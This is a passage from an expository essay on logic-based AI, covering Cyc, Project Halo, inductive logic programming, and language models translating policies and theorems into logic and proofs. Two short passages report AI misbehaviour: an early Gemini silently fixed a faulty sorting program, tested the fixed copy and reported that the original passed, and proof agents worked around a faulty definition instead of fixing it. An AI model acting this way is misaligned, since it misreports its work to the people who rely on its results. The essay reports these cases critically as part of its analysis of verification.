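These rates are a poor measure of productivity, even though they look surprisingly similar. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc knew about a thousand occupations, and its developers could have written a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Instead, they wrote one general statement that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. Writing the million rules would have made them seem far more productive but produced a worse knowledge base.

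Cyc also departed from the theory described earlier. Most of its assertions are true only by default, and it compares arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat wrote that the project "gave up completeness of inference" to gain expressiveness and efficiency. AURA instead allowed unsound steps. Both projects are weaker evidence for logic because neither offered the full guarantees of a Horn clause program.

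The date when Cyc was expected to begin learning for itself kept getting later. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind the project finally considered it ready. Liu concludes that Cyc failed. He says that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offered. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself.

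Lenat drew a different lesson, arguing in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that trustworthy AI would have to combine language models with explicit knowledge and inference of the kind found in Cyc. The language model would supply fluency and breadth, and the logic would supply reasoning that people could audit step by step. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus says he has argued throughout his career for bringing the two traditions together, and he credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make the symbolic side work.

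Liu judges Cyc against its original plan, while Lenat and Marcus proposed a new use for it, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Liu is right about the original plan. Language models now routinely handle sentences about boxes and pens, and they learned to do so largely from text, without a million handwritten axioms. That refutes Lenat's argument that hand-coding was the only way out of the impasse. The newer proposal remains open. Chaudhri and colleagues, who include veterans of both Cyc and Halo, published a paper in 2025 that came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They say the field has still not settled how far applications can get without explicit common sense. They are not neutral, since they want a new public knowledge base, but they also credit neural networks with much of the progress on tasks Lenat had intended for Cyc.

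### Why the work does not carry over

In the Halo pilot, the teams found no measurable benefit from starting with a large existing knowledge base. Such a benefit would make high costs matter less, because a chemistry knowledge base might then make biology cheaper to encode, and common sense might make every subject cheaper. Cycorp could draw on thousands of concepts from Cyc, and its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others. It still came last overall, slightly behind Ontoprise, which had started from nothing. This was partly because its system handled multiple-choice questions poorly and sometimes gave several answers. It did slightly better than its rivals on the section that asked for detailed answers.

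One obstacle is that people choose predicates and rules with certain questions in mind, which makes a knowledge base useful sooner but less useful for other questions. The experienced chemist who used AURA had a set of practice questions, and the finished knowledge base answered 73% of them. It scored only 18% on all the new questions, partly because the chemist had fitted it too closely to the practice set. Some of the new questions also needed step-by-step procedures that AURA could not represent. Ontoprise, by contrast, first encoded the textbook without looking at Vulcan's sample questions. Its rules covered about 30% of them, and the team had to revise the rules to reach 70%.

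Unstated assumptions also cause trouble. Cyc's developers first made each assertion as independent of context as they could and put them all into one large pool. They later had to add explicit contexts, each with its own assumptions. The assertion about noses, for instance, belongs to a context in which people can see and there is enough light. Anyone who uses it elsewhere has to check that those assumptions still hold. Most smaller knowledge bases, including the parking program, do not record such assumptions.

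Reusing rules also takes work. In *Using Prior Knowledge*, Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000) built a knowledge base from existing ones and divided the process into translation, comprehension, slicing, reformulation and merging. A school transport office that wanted to reuse the town's records of who is a resident would have to translate them into its own system's language and find out that the clerks go by postal address. It would then have to separate the rules about residents from those about fines, add dates to show where a child lived when term began, and reconcile the result with its own list of addresses. If the office needed only this one predicate, writing it from scratch would probably be quicker.

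How much knowledge can be reused varies. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied reuse during a research programme on large knowledge bases and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others (*Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?*). The researchers whose 2014 study produced the figures for KB Bio 101 considered what would happen if they moved on to four other life science textbooks, from a basic college text to a graduate one on neuroscience. They expected their methods to work well for books at a similar or lower level. But even books that covered the same topic differed in detail, so each would need its own version of the knowledge. The advanced books also relied more on scientific models and reasoning about them.

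General tools have been easier to reuse than specific content. AURA came with a library of basic concepts, such as attaching, moving and breaking, which scientists used in all three subjects, and the training course worked in India as well as in the United States. Moving a finished knowledge base to another formal language is harder. The researchers translated KB Bio 101 into answer set programming without losing anything, but lost some of its structure when they translated it into OWL, a widely used language for describing concepts on the web. According to the 2025 workshop paper, knowledge is generally still tied to the formalism it was first written in, and robotics researchers still build their robots' everyday knowledge separately for each project.

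Ownership can also prevent researchers from building freely on work that has already been paid for. The same paper says that restrictions on Cyc's intellectual property have held back any open community around it, and that the open-source version contains only a small fraction of the whole.

### Costs and benefits outside the totals

Totals such as $10,000 a page or 2,000 person-years combine different kinds of work. Liu's figure for Cyc does not separate writing down common sense from building the reasoning software or serving customers. The pilot's teams spent two weeks translating the exam questions into logic by hand, and every new question would require the same kind of work unless users or software could do it instead. AURA's hours per page exclude the time knowledge engineers had already spent building its library of concepts. None of the Halo figures includes the cost of keeping the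 knowledge up to date for decades, which XCON's upkeep suggests can be considerable.

The totals also leave out what people got for the money. The Halo researchers put their biology knowledge base into an electronic textbook called Inquire, which let students ask their own questions. In a trial, students who used Inquire scored higher than a control group, and none of them received a D or an F, while some of the control group did. The trial tested the whole textbook, so the knowledge base may explain only part of the difference. Cycorp remained in business for decades, which Liu considers unusual for a small technology company.

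None of these projects was a controlled comparison between logic and another approach. The pilot compared three ways of using formal languages, but Vulcan did not give a fourth team $700,000 to write an ordinary chemistry program or build a search engine for the textbook. Today a language model can pass the same kind of exam without anyone encoding a chapter for it. Language models have also begun to make writing rules cheaper. Their developers spend enormous sums on training, but that training covers every subject at once, so a cost per page of chemistry would mean very little.

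## How far rules can be learned from examples

Project Halo and Cyc paid people to write rules by hand. Inductive logic programming (ILP), the kind of machine learning that produced the Island Game rules, is meant to replace some of that work with a search.

An ILP task has three inputs. The background knowledge $B$ is a logic program that people already have. The positive examples $E^+$ are statements that should follow from the finished program, and the negative examples $E^-$ are statements that should not. The machine has to find a program $H$ such that

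$$B \cup H \models e \text{ for every } e \in E^+ \quad\text{and}\quad B \cup H \not\models e \text{ for every } e \in E^-,$$

where $\models$ now means that the statement follows from the program. Suppose the background knowledge describes a small family:

```
parent(ann, bea).    parent(dan, bea).    parent(bea, cal).
female(ann).         female(bea).
```

The positive examples are that Ann and Dan are grandparents of Cal. The negative examples are that Ann is not a grandparent of Bea, and Bea is not a grandparent of Cal. The table shows three possible sets of conditions for `grandparent(X,Y)`. Each underscore stands for any person.

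| Conditions | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `parent(X,_), parent(_,Y)` | X has a child and Y has a parent | too general: makes Ann a grandparent of her own daughter |
| `parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), female(X)` | X is a grandmother of Y | too narrow: misses Dan |
| `parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)` | X has a child who is a parent of Y | fits all four examples |

Four examples are enough here, and Cropper and Dumančić say in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (2020) that ILP systems can often learn from just one. But a program that fits the examples may still be wrong. Without the example about Dan, the grandmother rule would also fit, and only a preference for shorter programs would lead the machine to the right rule.

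### Counting the candidates

A person sees the right rule almost at once, but a machine has to search for it among many others. If a rule may use three variables, there are nine ways to fill a two-place predicate, from `parent(X,X)` to `parent(Z,Z)`. Two such predicates give 18 possible conditions and 153 pairs of conditions. Ten give 90 conditions, 4,005 pairs and 117,480 triples.

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give the general formula. With $p$ predicates of $a$ places each and $v$ variables, the number of ways to choose up to $m$ conditions is

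$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \binom{p\,v^a}{i}.$$

With ten predicates and up to three conditions per rule, there are 121,575 possible rules for `grandparent(X,Y)` and about 7.4 billion possible programs that consist of two of these rules.

Many candidate rules are pointless. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, count at least 3,183,545 short rules that a machine can build from eight simple predicates about lists and numbers. Some require a number to be both odd and even. Others require it to be odd and an integer, although every odd number is an integer.

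### Learning from failed candidates

Cropper and Morel's system Popper, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, uses each failed program to rule out others. An answer set solver proposes a program, and Prolog tests it on the examples. If the program is too general, Popper also discards every more general program. This is safe because Horn clause programs are monotonic. The first candidate in the table makes Ann a grandparent of Bea, and adding rules or removing conditions can't undo that. If a program is too narrow, Popper also discards its more restrictive versions, since adding conditions can't produce a missing conclusion.

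In an example from Cropper and Morel, the machine has to learn how to find the last element of a list and has eight candidate programs. The first one it tests is too narrow, which rules out two others, and the second is too general, which rules out two more. The third correctly reverses the list and takes its first element, so the machine finds a solution after testing three of the eight programs.

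Later versions of Popper also save rules that solve part of the problem and try to combine them with other rules. The grandmother rule is one of these, because it gets one positive example right and no negative ones wrong. If the search finishes, it shows that no smaller program within the permitted limits fits the examples.

Recent work has made this search much faster on some tasks. Two rules can be identical except for the names of their variables, and testing both wastes time. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025) added constraints that remove many of these duplicates in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*. On one toy train classification task, they varied the number of variables a rule could use and measured the time spent generating candidates.

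| Variables allowed | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | over an hour (stopped) | 17 seconds |

That task was especially favourable. Across 449 tasks, the constraints significantly reduced total learning time on 29% and increased it on 3%. Removing pointless rules before the search helped more often. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna spent ten seconds looking for such rules and reduced learning time on 42.5% of 419 tasks, in one case from ten hours to 33 seconds. With both methods, learning time stayed about the same on most tasks.

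### What experts still supply

People also narrow the search before it starts. They choose the background predicates and the permitted forms of rules, and researchers call these restrictions the language bias. One common kind, mode declarations, states which predicates a rule may use, how often, and with what types of argument. Another kind, called a metarule, fixes the shape of a rule and leaves the machine to choose the predicates:

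```
P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y).
```

If `parent` is the only two-place predicate available for the conditions, this metarule allows only one rule for `grandparent`, the correct one. The search is trivial only because the expert who chose the metarule already supplied the form of the rule.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) systems restrict the rules they consider. If the restrictions are too loose, the search takes too long, and if they are too tight, they exclude the answer. For example, Cropper and Dumančić point out that a system without a recursive metarule, a template for rules that refer to themselves, can't learn to find the last element of a list when the list can be any length. They call the trade-off "one of the major problems holding ILP back" from wide use.

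Users can greatly reduce the search by supplying more information. In *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs*, Morel (2018) requires users to state the type of each argument, such as a number or a list, so that the machine can skip rules that mix up types. He reports a cubic reduction in the number of candidates and the running time, relative to the number of typed predicates.

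Experts may also have to break up the task. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn rules for building towers from demonstrations. Learning the whole task at once would have made the search too large, so the researchers had Popper learn a series of smaller concepts, such as which materials belong on which level, and use earlier ones to define later ones. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) also divided up the learning of the circuit-testing rules for the trial of model-written explanations. They set five steps, fixed their order and named the predicate that the machine would define at each step.

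With ILP, experts no longer write the final rules, but they still choose the predicates by hand, which was one of the hardest parts of building Cyc and the Halo systems.

### Inventing and naming predicates

Suppose the expert supplies `mother` and `father` but forgets `parent`. The machine can still define `grandparent` with four rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers. It can also add a predicate of its own, which researchers call predicate invention:

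```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

ILP researchers often measure a program's size in literals, counting each conclusion and each condition as one. By that measure, invention reduces the program from 12 literals to seven. Invention also makes the search harder, because the machine has no examples of `inv`. It must find how many arguments the new predicate needs and how to define it, while also looking for the rule that uses it. Of 17 systems that Cropper and Dumančić compare, only three fully support predicate invention, and three more support it partly.

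Like `win_2_1` in the Island Game program, `inv` needs a more helpful name. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports promising results from using language models to suggest names for unnamed predicates in some hand-written rules. A plausible name can still be wrong, so somebody has to check it against the definition. If the examples had included only mothers, for instance, the machine might define `inv` by the second rule alone, and a language model might still call it `parent`.

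Language models can also invent predicates. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. They disguised each hand as a train, with cards as cars, suits as shapes and ranks as load numbers, to keep the models from relying on what they knew about poker. A language model proposed new predicates, Prolog ran them on some of the examples, and the model used the results to revise them. An older ILP system called Aleph then searched for the final rule. A run counted as a success only if it found the correct rule.

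| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Aleph alone, cards in fixed positions | 6 of 9 concepts |
| Invention by a language model, no checking | 58% of runs |
| Invention, with the model criticising its own work | 73% of runs |
| Invention, with checking by Prolog | 80% of runs |

The percentages are averages over seven models. For a straight (five cards in sequence), a model defined the lowest and highest rank and required them to differ by four, with no rank repeated. Aleph's search then added a separate rule for the ace-high straight, which the model's definition had missed.

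Aleph's score of zero makes ILP look weaker than it is. A rule for recognising a pair has to specify that two cards are different, and the researchers had not given Aleph a predicate for that. An expert could have written one in a single line. The experiment is better evidence that a language model can replace some of the expert's preparation, at least in one small domain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* presents solving predicate invention with language models as a research programme, not yet a finished result.

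### Letting a language model propose the rules

A language model can also search for rules. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solver that generates Popper's candidates with a language model and keeps Prolog to test them. It compares the two approaches on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark collection, including list processing, game rules and robot movements.

| Source of candidates | Tasks solved | Mean time | Mean rounds | Mean number of rules |
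|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's solver | 30 | 82 seconds | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 334 seconds | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 398 seconds | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1,632 seconds | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The language models needed fewer rounds but more time. They also needed less help. The researchers gave them only the mode declarations, while Popper also had limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules. When the researchers replaced the predicate names with codes such as `p1`, the models still solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average, so they were not just guessing from the names. They may, however, have seen similar problems in training.

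When Popper finishes its search, it has shown that no smaller permitted program fits the examples. The language models don't offer this guarantee, and may miss a program that fits. But any program that passes the Prolog test is right on all the examples, whichever system proposed it.

One task shows that rules can fit the examples and still be wrong. The task was to learn the rules of a standard method for working out which variables in a computer program can point to which data, with no negative examples. Gemini produced the four textbook rules. Popper found rules that fitted the examples by coincidence and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. GPT found a correct rule but, while trying to shorten it, introduced a mistake that the examples did not reveal.

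The benchmark is also easy, since every system got full marks, and its programs average fewer than three rules. None of the examples contained errors, so the results don't show how well the systems would learn from the messier data that most organisations have.

### When some examples are wrong

The basic definition of an ILP task requires a program to fit every example, so one mistake can change which program is learned. If a clerk wrongly records that Dan is not a grandparent of Cal, the correct rule contradicts a negative example and the grandmother rule fits every example. The background knowledge may also contain false facts or lack a predicate that the correct program needs.

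The original Popper could not handle wrong examples. A later version, MaxSynth, allows some errors and looks for the program with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{size in literals} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}.$$

A false positive is a negative example that the program wrongly derives, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. Suppose there are ten real grandparent pairs, six with a grandmother and four with a grandfather, and the clerk marked one grandfather pair as negative.

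| Program | Size | False positives | False negatives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| grandmother rule | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| grandparent rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A system that tolerates errors can still choose the correct rule when an example is wrong, but its search is slower because a failed candidate rules out fewer others. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) shows which candidates such a system can still discard. A program's score is the number of examples it classifies correctly minus the number of literals it contains. If a program misses three positive examples, a more general version can gain at most three points by covering them, so the system can discard any such version that is more than three literals longer.

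The same calculation makes rules for rare cases harder to learn. A rule with one conclusion and five conditions adds six to the total that MaxSynth minimizes, so it is worth including only if it corrects more than six examples. If a set of citizenship records included three for abandoned babies, MaxSynth would leave out a rule of that length and treat those records as errors.

*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) combined MaxSynth with language models that read short descriptions, chose the predicates and rule limits, and turned the descriptions into facts. The paper tested this system on two artificial tasks, with 10% of the training labels reversed. One task was to learn which shoes suit a business occasion, and the other was Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. Two other methods used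 language models to write the rules directly. The ranges show how accuracy on correctly labelled test cases varied with the language model.

| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Language model chooses predicates, MaxSynth finds rules | 88% | 77–81% |
| Language model writes rules as code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| Language model writes rules in English | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The combination did best on Zendo, where the rules concern relations between pieces, but writing code worked better for shoes. Each run had only about 20 test cases, so small differences mean little. Accuracy also fell as the researchers raised the share of wrong labels to 20%. One learned rule shown in the paper accepts any shoes that are formal and expensive, but the rule used to create the data also required black leather. With so few examples, some of them mislabeled, the extra conditions may not have been worth adding.

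Researchers are also applying these methods to real data. *HyDI* (2026) uses Popper with a similar cost function to learn rules for classifying chemicals, partly because it tolerates errors. *World2Rules* (2026) uses Popper to learn aviation safety rules from several noisy sources. It splits the data into subsets, learns rules from each, and removes rules with too little support, since these often reflect errors in the data. A true rule about a rare danger could also have too little support, so someone who knows aviation would need to check the removed rules.

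## How well language models translate text into logic

Inductive logic programming needs examples, but many organisations already have their rules in writing, as statutes, contracts or policies. Translating such text into a formal language used to take years of expert work, as Project Halo showed. A language model can now write a first draft in seconds. Usually, the model chooses predicates and writes the text as facts and rules, and a solver derives the answer. If the solver rejects the program, the model uses the error message to repair it and tries again.

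Two systems from 2023 helped establish this division of labour. *Logic-LM*, by Pan, Albalak and colleagues, used the solver's error messages to revise its translations. *LINC*, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues, translated each problem several times and took a majority vote on the answers.

### One sentence and three drafts

Suppose a library's policy is "Members may borrow unless they owe a fine." Mia and Raj are members, and Raj owes a fine. A model might begin with this:

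```
member(mia).    member(raj).    owes_fine(raj).

may_borrow(X) :- not owes_fine(X).                       % draft 1
```

An answer set solver rejects draft 1 and reports that `X` is "unsafe", because no condition determines which people `X` can stand for. The model can use that message to add the missing condition:

```
may_borrow(X) :- member(X), not owes_fine(X).            % draft 2
```

Draft 2 is correct. But the model could also have made this repair:

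```
may_borrow(X) :- member(X), not owes_fine(_).            % draft 3
```

The underscore stands for any person, so draft 3 lets members borrow only when nobody owes a fine. The solver reports no error.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | no | yes | yes |
| Is the answer for Raj right? | no answer | yes | yes |
| Is the answer for Mia right? | no answer | yes | no |
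| Does it mean what the policy means? | no | yes | no |

The table separates three easily confused measures: whether a program runs, whether its answers are right, and whether it is faithful (has the same meaning as the text). Error messages help only with getting a program to run. Draft 3 would get full marks on a test with questions only about Raj.

The policy sentence doesn't mention people who are not members, but even draft 2 excludes them, because the program treats whatever it cannot prove as false. This is probably what the library wants, but someone should check with the library.

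### Right answers

Models now do very well on problems that state everything the solver needs. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) contains 64 problems, such as puzzles, timetables and graph problems, each in an easy and a hard version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, wrote answer set programs for them, ran and revised the programs, and decided when to stop. It solved all 128 problems in every run, with two runs on each easy problem and three on each hard one. The hard problems took 7.7 executions on average, and the hardest, about assembling DNA sequences, took 26.

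Earlier results were much worse. Szeider cites a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, working without feedback, wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. The best published score on an earlier set of 200 problems was 58.5%. Some of the gap between that score and newer results comes from the marking, which compared the text of each program with a reference answer and failed many correct programs that were written differently.

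ASP-Bench instead checks whether the solution satisfies the problem. This is fairer, but it can't detect every mistake in the program. One of the easy problems concerns knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Alice says that Bob is a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie says that Alice is a knight. Claude's program represents Bob's statement with four rules that have no conclusion. Such a rule forbids its conditions from all being true together, so each one excludes a combination:

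| Rule | Bob | Alice | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | knight | knight | knave |
| 2 | knight | knave | knight |
| 3 | knave | knight | knight |
| 4 | knave | knave | knave |

Rules 1 and 2 apply if Bob tells the truth, and rules 3 and 4 apply if he lies. The only solution is that Bob is a knight and the others are knaves. If a model left out rules 1 and 2, the solver would still find only this solution, because Charlie's statement already forces Charlie and Alice to be the same type. The program would therefore pass the benchmark despite missing half of what Bob's statement means.

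The loss is harmless in a puzzle with one answer, but it matters in a policy, because the program has to decide future cases that may depend on the missing rules. The problems in ASP-Bench are also unusually complete. Szeider created them with help from the same model that later solved them, and each description specifies exactly what the solution must contain, while few regulations are that precise.

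Informal text is harder to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. The models translated these goals into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the failures came from ambiguous wording. A policy may have 50 sentences. With 96% accuracy on each sentence and independent errors, the chance of getting all 50 right would be $0.96^{50}$, or about 13%.

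### Faithful translations

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured faithfulness directly. They had three small models translate English sentences into first-order logic, which can express more than Horn clauses, and compared the results with reference formulas. On three sets of simple sentences, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched. On a new set of longer sentences, 57% of 3,000 translations were well formed, but only 23% were right.

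The models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) were already old and weak by 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. The gap between 57% and 23% is more informative, because it shows that well over half of the formulas a solver could have read meant something different from the English.

### Policies

Companies have begun to use such translations to control what AI systems do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one attempt, for an AI agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy in English and coded checks by hand for 23 of the rules. A language model translated the policy into Cedar, Amazon's access-control language, and its translation covered more of the 88 rules than the hand-written checks did. Cedar's tools looked for syntax errors, conflicting rules and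 rules that had no effect, and the model got up to three chances to fix what they found. A rule with the wrong meaning could still pass these checks.

Each case has to be translated into logic, as well as the policy. *PL-Guard* (2026) turns a written policy into ProbLog, a version of Prolog that handles probabilities. Its predicates describe a user's request and a chatbot's reply, so each new conversation has to be turned into facts before the rules can apply. In the library, suppose Raj writes that he has paid his fine but the desk has not updated its records. Whether `owes_fine(raj)` holds is a matter of judgement, and more care over draft 2 won't settle it. People have time to review the rules once, but not to check the facts drawn from thousands of conversations a day.

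Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer defines a policy, tests it and attaches it to a chatbot. Language models then translate questions and answers into logic, and the software checks whether the chatbot's answers agree with the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure is a best case, and it doesn't measure how many wrong responses get through. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces tools for improving it. For example, if the library had installed draft 3, the service would correct a chatbot that rightly told Mia she could borrow a book.

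### Whole theories

Sentences in a long text also depend on one another, as the nationality team found when a late section changed what "parent" meant. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by formalising most of a textbook that runs from basic logic to the theory behind Prolog, in about 85,000 lines of Lean. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 did most of the work, but the team's experts still spent about six person-months reviewing it and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

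Many of the problems arose because the textbook stated an assumption far from where an agent needed it. An assumption might appear once, at the start of a section, and an agent working on a later theorem would miss it. In one case, an agent was formalising a rule for proving general statements, which says that if we can prove something about a person $y$ without assuming anything about $y$ in particular, we may conclude that it is true of everyone. The textbook gives the condition that nothing in particular is assumed about $y$ at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without that condition, the assumption that $y$ owes a fine would lead to the conclusion that everyone owes a fine.

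Lean accepted the definition because the faulty rule of inference was still well-formed. The problem appeared only when the agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't determine whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. Feng and colleagues found that agents in this position tended to work around a faulty statement instead of correcting it, so more and more of the theory depended on it. Human experts then had to find the original error and have everything built on it redone.

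The team also used the finished work to test 17 models. For each of 327 definitions, theorems and other items, a model received the textbook passage and correct formal versions of everything the passage relied on. The best model got 20.3% right. An answer counted as right only if a program could establish that it was equivalent to the reference version, so the test may have rejected some legitimate alternatives.

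Models can finish large projects despite low scores on such a test, if they have time and a proof checker. In the summer of 2026, the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel asked Claude to formalise the main theorem of a new research paper in financial mathematics, using Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) reports that he had a finished proof after three weeks and more than 100,000 lines, and that he mostly just encouraged Claude to keep going. He calls himself "quite clueless" about the subject. Isabelle could check that the proof was valid, but someone who knows the field would have to judge whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

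### Cheaper proofs about software

The drop in effort is clearest in software verification, which means proving that a program has some property. The standard example of the earlier effort is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

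The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. The team turned each test into a statement about all of them, which in outline is

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally on } x.$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, which requires that they never crash, misuse memory or fail one of their own internal checks. The programs are compiled for RISC-V processors and run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs also rely on a formal model of the processor and of Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never use, or establish that a library's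 output is right. A file-compression library could satisfy the proven statement and still corrupt every file if no internal check tested for corruption.

The seL4 proof established much more, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the two costs are not directly comparable. The change is still very large, and the work was immediately useful. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

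The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that nobody would need to read such proofs, because if a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. For this reason, he considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. Separating finding a proof from checking it also lets people trust a solver they haven't inspected.

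### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Kleppmann's argument covers the proof but not the statement it proves. Quinn and von Hippel (2026), who work on formal methods, warn in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* that a checked proof may establish something other than what its readers believe. A badly chosen definition can make a theorem trivially true, and a model can verify a simplified copy of a program instead of the original. When Quinn and von Hippel asked an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program, it corrected the program, ran the tests on the corrected version and reported that the program had passed.

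Such mismatches also occur in mathematics research. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, with machine-checked files for some of the results. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 such files, or 13%, did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

People therefore still have to read the specification, and the experiments with temporal logic showed that they often misread one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling the system. A proof can also leave out software that the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a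 memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

The objection matters more when the statement is harder to get right. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he wrote with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown reports that every independent checking program run on the proof has accepted it. Nobody has read the proof, but people had reviewed the definition of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library before the proof existed. The fuzz tests gave the software project a similar advantage, because programmers had written them for another purpose and "does not crash" is fairly easy to define.

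A logic program for a statute has no such short statement to check it against. The 500 rules of the nationality program are themselves the specification. If draft 3 is the library's only formal document, we can't find its errors by proving things about it, only by comparing it with the English policy.

### Translating the same text several times

Anyone making that comparison can find doubtful passages by having a model translate a sentence several times and using a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. If they aren't, the text may be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied this method to medical device requirements and found ambiguities that had not been apparent.

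Agreement among translations is less informative than disagreement, because the same model can make the same mistake ten times. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested how well agreement works on 20 security statements from AWS, with experts judging the results. They called a formula unsafe if enforcing it could allow something the English statement forbids. The formula that most translations agreed on was unsafe in five of the 20 cases, and the one a language model picked as the most consistent was unsafe in two.

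Their own method was safe in all 20. It arranges the candidates from stricter to looser and compares neighbours. For the library, a model might produce these three candidates for a condition that every loan must meet:

- A: the borrower is a member and owes no fine.
- B: the borrower is a member.
- C: the borrower owes no fine.

A solver can show that A implies both B and C. Once a language model has judged that A is strict enough, the method starts from A and checks whether it can relax the condition to B. It asks the language model whether the extra loans that B would allow, those to members who owe a fine, comply with the policy, rather than whether B itself matches the policy. They don't comply, so the method rejects B. It rejects C in the same way, because C would allow loans to people who aren't members.

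These narrow questions made a large difference. When Acar and Goldweber asked the same model about each formula as a whole, its choices were unsafe in 25% of the cases, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. If the model wrongly refuses to relax a condition, the library's rule is stricter than necessary but still safe, so a violation can get through only when the model wrongly agrees to relax one.

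Twenty cases are too few to establish a low error rate. A method that failed one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20. The researchers confirmed three unsafe choices in a further 152 statements. There may have been more, because they inspected only those that a language model had flagged.

### Testing examples

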